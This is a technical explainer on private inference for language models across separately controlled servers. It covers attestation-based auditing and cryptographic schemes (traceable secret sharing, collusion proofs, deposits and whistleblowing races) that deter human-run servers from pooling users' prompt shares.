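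The two parties in Meta's system own the data they put in, so each can protect its own data by refusing to share it. The people the data describes don't have this option. Even with Meta's resources, adding a new advertiser initially took months.

The custody firms split customers' signing keys between several hardware modules, but in each case one firm installs and maintains all the modules. Customers have to trust that the firm set up the modules honestly, and they can't check. A firm could lock itself out afterwards to limit the damage from a later break-in, but then it couldn't fix bugs.

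None of these systems runs a language model. Telemetry servers mostly add numbers, which needs far less communication than private inference. Liu and colleagues list private inference among the applications that companies have not widely deployed because of its cost. Belikov and Fedotov (2026) argue in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* that many deployments would struggle to find independent operators. They have an interest in making this argument because they propose a competing method based on trusted hardware, but the argument fits the ISRG's experience.

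### Keeping servers close but under separate control

Separating the servers makes the computation slower, which gives companies a reason to put them in one place. In protocols based on secret sharing, the servers must wait for each other's messages before they can continue. A thousand rounds would take 50 seconds if each round trip took 50 milliseconds, but 2 milliseconds if it took 2 microseconds, as on a very fast local network. Sending large amounts of data out of a cloud also costs money. Liu and colleagues suspect that the delay and expense have pushed designers towards weaker forms of separation.

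Liu and colleagues propose keeping the servers close together but under the control of different organisations. Two large cloud companies could build small datacentres on the same city block, each with its own staff and guards, and connect them by cable. A 150-metre cable that carries 200 gigabits per second costs about $500, and a signal takes about a microsecond to travel 200 metres. Smaller organisations could split their data between the two companies. Liu and colleagues knew of no such service in 2025.

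The organisations can also put their own servers in the same commercial data centre, which rents out space, power and network connections. The data centre's owner doesn't control the software, but it has physical access to all the servers and could attach a device that reads their memory. Liu and colleagues suggest hiring guards or developing tamper-proof cages that erase a server's data when someone opens them, but they leave the design of the cages to future work.

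In their tests, faster networking helped only after they rewrote the software. They used MP-SPDZ, widely used software for multi-party computation, to multiply a 1024-by-1024 matrix by a vector under semi-honest security. Switching to a faster method of network access alone made the program slower. After they redesigned how it handled messages and threads, it ran about ten times faster than the original. They estimate, optimistically, that moving from long-distance to local networks could eventually bring a thousandfold gain.

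### Letting users check the servers

Dauterman and colleagues propose that users audit the servers themselves, so that a developer doesn't have to recruit other organisations. The developer publishes its code and runs it inside protected hardware on several clouds. The hardware reports a fingerprint of the code and keeps a log of every version it has run. Users check that the fingerprints match the published code and each other. If a server runs the wrong code, a user gets proof that anyone can verify.

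Running each server inside protected hardware limits what an administrator can do, because logging in to a cloud account isn't enough to read what is inside. It also shifts much of the trust to the hardware's manufacturer, so Dauterman and colleagues recommend using a different type of hardware for each server. Few companies make such hardware, so a system with many servers would have to use some types more than once.

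The design by Dauterman and colleagues also lets the developer run one server without protected hardware. In a two-server system, the developer would then know one share of every prompt, and only the other server's protected hardware would stop it from reading the prompts. A developer could also hide a backdoor in an update. The log would show the change, but users might not recognise the backdoor even if they read the code. For very sensitive uses, Dauterman and colleagues suggest that developers consider giving up the ability to release updates.

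### Questions to ask about a deployment

A user who is considering a private inference service can ask its operators these questions:

- Who can log in to each server as an administrator, and whose name is on each cloud account? A researcher told DL News that people could easily have discovered Multichain's reliance on a single cloud account or legal entity.
- Who owns each operator, and which countries' courts can order it to hand over data? The contract should also say what happens if one operator buys another, for example that the operators will warn users and delete old shares first.
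- Does the system use a dealer or a helper, and who runs it? A service that advertises two independent servers may depend on a third organisation as well.
- Who writes the software on the servers and on the user's own device, and who can update it? It helps if the code is public and the user can check which version is running.
- How does the user's device get the servers' encryption keys? If one organisation supplies both keys, it may be able to substitute its own.
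- Does one operator depend on the other for most of its income? A small company whose only customer is the other operator has little reason to refuse a request for its records.
- What does each operator keep after it has sent the answer, and for how long? Since deletion by either of two operators is enough, a user can choose the one with the stricter policy and hold it to that in a contract.

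## Making collusion risky: tracing, whistleblowing and deposits

Contracts and reputation discourage servers from colluding, but a server may still sell its shares if the price is high and nobody can prove the sale. Some cryptographers therefore assume that every server will do whatever pays best, and try to make pooling shares unprofitable. This requires evidence that would convince a judge and a penalty larger than the gain from colluding.

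### Tracing shares that a server sells

Goyal, Song and Srinivasan (2021), in *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, imagine a client, Alice, who has split her data among several servers, and a buyer who publicly offers each server $100 for its share. The buyer publishes a program that rebuilds the data from whatever the servers send in, and promises that Alice will never be able to prove who sold.

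With ordinary shares, the buyer can keep that promise. In the earlier Shamir example, the first of three servers holds 47. If 47 turns up in the buyer's files, the server can say that Alice picked the line 7 + 40z, so she also knew the 47 and could have planted it. In the scheme of Goyal and colleagues, Alice and each server create the server's share in a two-party computation, and Alice never learns it.

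The buyer can respond by asking for each share with any identifying marks removed, or encrypted so that only the program can read it. The tracing procedure therefore runs the program many times on altered versions of the servers' submissions and uses the results to extract evidence against at least one seller. A dishonest Alice can't fabricate such evidence against an honest server, even if all the other servers help her.

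To start tracing, Alice must be lucky enough to get hold of the program, the instructions to the sellers and the processed shares. That could happen if the buyer is her undercover agent or resells the material to her, or if the police seize it. The scheme also works only when rebuilding the secret takes at least four shares, which excludes two-server systems and 2-out-of-3 sharing. Goyal and colleagues leave open the case where the buyer and the sellers run a secure computation together instead of submitting anything.

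In a later version of the problem, a few corrupt servers sell a program that contains their shares and outputs the secret once the buyer adds the missing ones. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) shows that sellers can easily build programs that defeat the tracing guarantees of all earlier schemes, and it presents schemes that meet a stronger definition of traceability. *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) proves an impossibility result for programs that remember earlier queries. A tracer has to query the program repeatedly, and a program with memory can change its behaviour during testing.

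Tracing also used to require a designated tracer with a secret key. In *Towards Public Tracing* (Dey, Hajra and colleagues, 2026), a large enough group of share holders can trace together, and anyone can check their verdict. For systems whose servers share a decryption key, Papon (2026) criticises the same reliance on a central tracer in *Public Traceability in Threshold Decryption*, and *Threshold Traitor Tracing with Public Traceability* (2026) presents a design that doesn't need a central tracer.

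Publishing data that lets anyone check a share can also help the sellers, because their program can use that data to reject the fake shares that a tracer feeds it. Luong, Park and colleagues (2025) counter this with dummy shares that the program can't distinguish from real ones.

If enough servers pool their shares to rebuild the secret themselves, they can sell the prompt directly, and Alice has no program to test.

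### Why a signature on each share proves little

When two servers pool shares privately, only the colluders can have proof of it. Dziembowski and colleagues try to give one colluder proof it can use against another. Each server first leaves a deposit with a judge. The judge could be a smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. If anyone proves that a server took part in reconstructing the secret early, the judge confiscates that server's deposit.

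Having the client sign every share would not reliably prove that a server leaked its share. If server B's share were 48 and A showed the judge a signed 48, B would seem to have sent it. But B can send A the 48 without the signature, and the client could frame an honest B by giving A a signed copy of B's share.

Colluders can also reconstruct a hidden prompt value inside a second secure computation. It takes A's share, 60, and B's share, 48, and outputs only what they want to know. If they ask whether the value is greater than 5, both learn that it is, but neither learns the exact value or the other's share, so neither has a number to show the judge.

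### A search that one colluder has to do alone

Dziembowski and colleagues block this by requiring a large number of hashes to reconstruct the secret. One machine can compute hashes quickly, but computing them inside a secure computation is orders of magnitude slower. The colluders therefore have to let one of them compute the hashes alone, which leaves that colluder with proof of the collusion.

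Suppose server A picks the random number 1,204, server B picks 7,731, and the client picks a short number between 0 and 99, say 62. In a small secure computation, the three add the servers' numbers to get 8,935, hash 8,935 together with 62, and send the hash to the judge. The client uses the short number to help encrypt its secret.

To read the secret, the servers must combine their random numbers and try short numbers until the hash matches the fingerprint. Whoever does this learns both the combined number, 8,935, and the secret, 62. An honest B never reveals its random number, 7,731, so A could not have found 8,935 even with the client's help. If A shows the judge both numbers, the judge can check them with a single hash and fine B.

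The full scheme uses many such puzzles and builds the encryption key from one bit of each answer. Suppose colluders could compute about a billion hashes inside a secure computation. With 128 puzzles, the formula of Dziembowski and colleagues makes each short number 27 bits long, and solving all the puzzles takes about 8.6 billion hashes on average. A graphics processor can do that in seconds, but the colluders could not finish in time inside a secure computation. The honest servers need only 128 hashes inside a secure computation, when the client first shares the secret.

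The guarantee covers partial information as well as the whole secret. If the colluders reconstruct a secret one time in ten, one of them can prove it about one time in ten. But honest servers never obtain the proof, and the colluders can choose who does the search. If they always choose the same trusted member, only that member can report the others.

The version for larger groups sets up puzzles between pairs of servers, so the number of jointly computed hashes grows with the square of the number of servers. With 128 puzzles per pair, ten servers would need about 12,800 hashes.

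In June 2025, Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues announced a stronger scheme. It produces proof of collusion even when colluders who distrust one another use a third party they all trust, such as a smart contract. The honest servers also no longer have to compute hashes inside a secure computation, so designers can choose a hash function that is very slow to compute that way.

### Racing to report

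A colluder who can prove the collusion still needs a reason to report it. *Rational Threshold Cryptosystems* (Yakira, Grayevsky and Asayag, 2019) has every participant leave a deposit with an escrow service. If one of them reports collusion, the escrow rewards the reporter and takes everyone else's deposit. The paper compares the colluders' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by betraying the others.

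Gong and colleagues also use a race, but make no assumption about how the colluders pooled their shares. The first party to prove that it knows something about the secret wins, and all the others pay. This deters collusion if at least two members of every possible coalition care about money, because the slower of the two expects to lose the race and so refuses to collude.

Honest servers can lose their deposits too. Suppose any three of seven servers can rebuild the secret, and two malicious servers join a third to do so, not caring what it costs them. The third can report the collusion first and collect the reward. The judge cannot tell who took part, so the four honest servers lose their deposits along with the two malicious ones.

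Gong and colleagues solve this by restricting which groups can rebuild the secret. With seven servers, they allow only the groups 123, 145, 167, 256, 346, 357 and 247, and larger groups that contain one of these. Any two servers belong to exactly one of the seven trios, so if servers 1 and 4 report, the judge knows that the third colluder was server 5 and fines only that server.

Reports from different trios could mislead the judge. If servers 1, 4 and 5 collude while servers 3, 4 and 6 also collude, and servers 1 and 3 report first, their reports point to server 2, which is innocent. Extra rules therefore fine a late reporter when more than two servers report. Servers that expect to be late then do not report, and the remaining reports point to a single trio.

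Honest servers in this seven-server arrangement lose nothing even if two others are malicious. But the arrangement deters collusion only if every server is self-interested, and it is easier to disrupt. Three missing servers can prevent a legitimate reconstruction, whereas five would have to be missing if any three servers could reconstruct.

### When colluders bind each other

The race assumes that colluders can't stop one another from reporting. Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Omertà*, point out that colluders can use deposits and smart contracts as easily as the people trying to stop them. Before pooling their shares, they can each pay into a second contract that punishes any of them who reports. They can also study the official scheme before designing their own.

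Suppose two servers can each gain $1,000 by pooling their shares. To prevent this, the client requires each to deposit $1,100. If exactly one report arrives, the reporter gets both deposits, or $2,200. If two or more arrive, the judge keeps both deposits. The table shows each server's net gain or loss, including the $1,000 from collusion. It leaves out the tiny extra amount the scheme uses to break ties.

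| What the servers do | Server A | Server B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay honest | $0 | $0 |
| Collude, and neither reports | +$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| Collude, and A reports | +$2,100 | −$100 |
| Collude, and both report | −$100 | −$100 |
| Collude under a pact that moves $150 from A to B, and A reports | +$1,950 | +$50 |

Without a pact, an arrangement in which both servers keep quiet is unstable, because either can gain another $1,100 by reporting. Once anyone reports, at least one server ends up worse off than if it had stayed honest. That server would anticipate this and refuse to collude.

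The pact in the last row solves the colluders' problem without forbidding reports. A reports, collects both deposits and passes $150 to B, so the colluders get all their money back and keep what they earned from the shares. In a simpler pact, each colluder could put up a large deposit that is burned if anyone reports.

Kelkar and colleagues prove that a pact with large enough deposits can defeat any such scheme, even if reports are anonymous and the proof identifies every colluder. A scheme can still make the pact expensive. If the official deposit exceeds each colluder's gain by some extra amount, the pact must hold more than t times that amount, where t is the corruption threshold. (Their paper uses the number of servers needed to collude, t + 1, instead of t.) In the example, the extra amount is $100 and t is 1, so a pact holding $100 fails and one holding $150 succeeds.

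This protection is weakest in the arrangements that private inference uses most. Two servers with additive shares and three with replicated shares both have t = 1, so colluders must come up with only about one more dollar for each dollar added to the official deposit. With eleven Shamir servers and t = 5, they must come up with five. In an example from Kelkar and colleagues, a thousand participants must all collude, and an extra $1,000 deposit from each protects against pacts of up to roughly a million dollars.

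In larger groups, servers that refused to collude also lose their deposits, because the judge takes every server's deposit when a report arrives.

### How much one leak is worth

The $1,000 gain in the example came from a single act, but some leaks keep bringing in money. In *When One Leak Pays Forever*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) study groups that sell the ability to decrypt something again and again, and work out how large a one-time penalty must be to stop them.

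The model divides time into rounds, which could be days. The colluders can leak once, after which they pay the penalty and take no further part. A discount factor makes later income count for less. With daily rounds and a factor of 0.99, $1,000 tomorrow is worth $990 today, and $1,000 the day after is worth $980.10.

A penalty makes leaking unprofitable at all times if it is at least the discounted value of everything one leak gives access to, measured when that value is highest. If the penalty is smaller, the colluders can behave honestly until that time and then profit by leaking. For example, if a secret earns v per round forever and the discount factor is 0.99 per round, the penalty must be at least v + 0.99v + 0.99²v + … = v ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100v.

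The table applies this rule to a leak worth $1,000 a day. The last column assumes the client can identify the leakers 40% of the time. Lin and colleagues multiply the fine by the chance of paying it, so the fine must be 2.5 times as large.

| What one leak opens | Penalty needed | Fine needed if tracing works 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| That day's secret only | $1,000 | $2,500 |
| 30 days, until the next key change | About $26,000 | About $65,000 |
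| Every later day | $100,000 | $250,000 |

If two servers must work together to recover the secret and both lose their deposits for colluding, each can deposit half the total penalty. If any two of three servers can recover it, all three must deposit half, because any pair might collude.

The penalty must also cover the most valuable leak, not just the typical one. Lin and colleagues examine 196,691 attacks on Ethereum in which traders profited by placing their own orders around someone else's. The median attack earned $24.07 and the largest earned $20,084.01. To cover one key used for 32 blocks, the penalty would need to be $770 based on the median and $642,688 based on the maximum. Prompts probably vary just as much in value, since most are worth nothing to an outsider and a few might reveal an unannounced merger.

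### Long-lived weights and fresh prompts

Pooling the shares of a model's weights once reveals the weights permanently, so the penalty has to cover everything a stolen copy could earn. If a copy earned $1,000 a day for 100 days, until a better model made it worthless, the total would be about $63,400 with earnings discounted by 1% a day. A model that cost $100 million to train could be worth far more than most operators can deposit.

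Prompt shares look much easier to protect. They are new for each query, so a $1,000 penalty seems enough for prompts worth $1,000 each.

This figure is too low if the servers keep old shares. Lin and colleagues count only secrets exposed from the day of the leak onward, because their main examples involve secrets that soon become public, such as pending blockchain transactions. They note that a leaked key may also expose ballots from past elections, in which case the penalty they calculate is only a minimum. The same is true of prompts, since two servers that had kept a year of shares could sell 365 prompts at once, for $365,000 if each still fetched $1,000.

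One remedy is to delete old shares, as described earlier. Another is to charge colluders for each prompt they expose instead of once per incident. Lin and colleagues show that a charge per compromised round deters leaks of any number of rounds, provided the charge is at least the value of the most valuable round. The servers still need enough money to pay the total.

Lin and colleagues assume that a leak becomes public and ends the leakers' role. If colluders could instead pay the penalty once and carry on, they would collect the value of every later round, even though each round had its own key. The penalty for pooling prompts would then rise from $1,000 to $100,000, the same as for a reusable secret. The penalty must also be larger when exposure is less likely, and exposure is unlikely for servers that otherwise follow the protocol.

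### Where inference does not fit

Dziembowski and colleagues designed their scheme for secrets that will become public, such as sealed bids, votes and documents under embargo. The proof of collusion is valid only until the agreed release, because after that anyone who took part in the legitimate reconstruction has it. The servers can then get their deposits back. A prompt has no release date, so the deposits would have to stay locked for as long as the prompt mattered. Colluders would also have years to run the slow search inside a secure computation, so the puzzles would have to be hard enough that the search couldn't finish in that time.

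A more basic problem is that the scheme works by slowing joint computation on the secret, which is exactly what private inference requires. The client could store a prompt in this form, but the servers would have to convert it into ordinary shares before running a model on it. Two servers could then pool those shares, or the activations computed from them, without solving any puzzles.

Goyal and colleagues have a version for outsourced computation that makes shares of every intermediate value traceable, as well as shares of the input. Otherwise, servers could safely sell the intermediate shares instead. Before each query, the client runs a preparatory protocol with the servers. After that, the client's work depends only on the size of the input and output.

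The guaranteed chance of catching a seller shrinks as the computation grows. If rebuilding a secret takes four of five servers and the buyer's program always works, Goyal and colleagues' formula gives about 83% for a stored secret, ignoring a constant factor that they don't specify. For a computation the size of the earlier matrix product, with 75 million multiplications, it gives about one in 30 million. At those odds, a fine would have to be about $30 billion to outweigh a $1,000 sale. The actual chance of tracing the seller may be higher, because the formula gives only a lower bound.

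The race to report has a different weakness, which Kelkar and colleagues describe for a service that backs up a customer's secret key, but they leave solving it to future work. The customer could give the key to one server, which would falsely report collusion and split the reward with the customer. Even a rule that only servers may report doesn't prevent this. A client could do the same with its prompt if knowing the prompt counted as proof of collusion.

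Servers that hold shares of a model's weights could also collude to sell answers without recording the queries, which the model's owner might want to prevent. Kelkar and colleagues consider services that log every request publicly and let a client collect a reward by proving that it received an answer missing from the log. They prove that such a reward scheme is impossible if the log reveals nothing about the requests, because nobody can then tell which request is missing. A log of private inference would normally hide the prompts in this way.

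They can avoid this problem by logging a one-way fingerprint of each request, but this is safe only if requests are hard to guess, and many prompts are short or predictable. The client also needs an answer that anyone can verify without other information, such as a digital signature, and ordinary text from a language model can't be verified this way.

Someone also has to decide how large the deposits should be. Kelkar and colleagues can estimate the gain from collusion for a wallet from the value of its contents, but they say the value of an arbitrary decrypted message could be unlimited. They suggest insurance for such cases. The client names the amount it wants to protect, pays a premium, and receives compensation if someone reports collusion. The premium discourages clients from tying up the servers' money needlessly.

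A company could offer this insurance for prompts, but the servers' deposits must cover all the insured clients at once. A thousand clients who each wanted $10,000 of cover would require $10 million in deposits. The servers could safely get their deposits back only once the prompts no longer mattered or one server had deleted its shares.

None of these schemes deters a company that secretly owns every server, because it has no partner who could report it.
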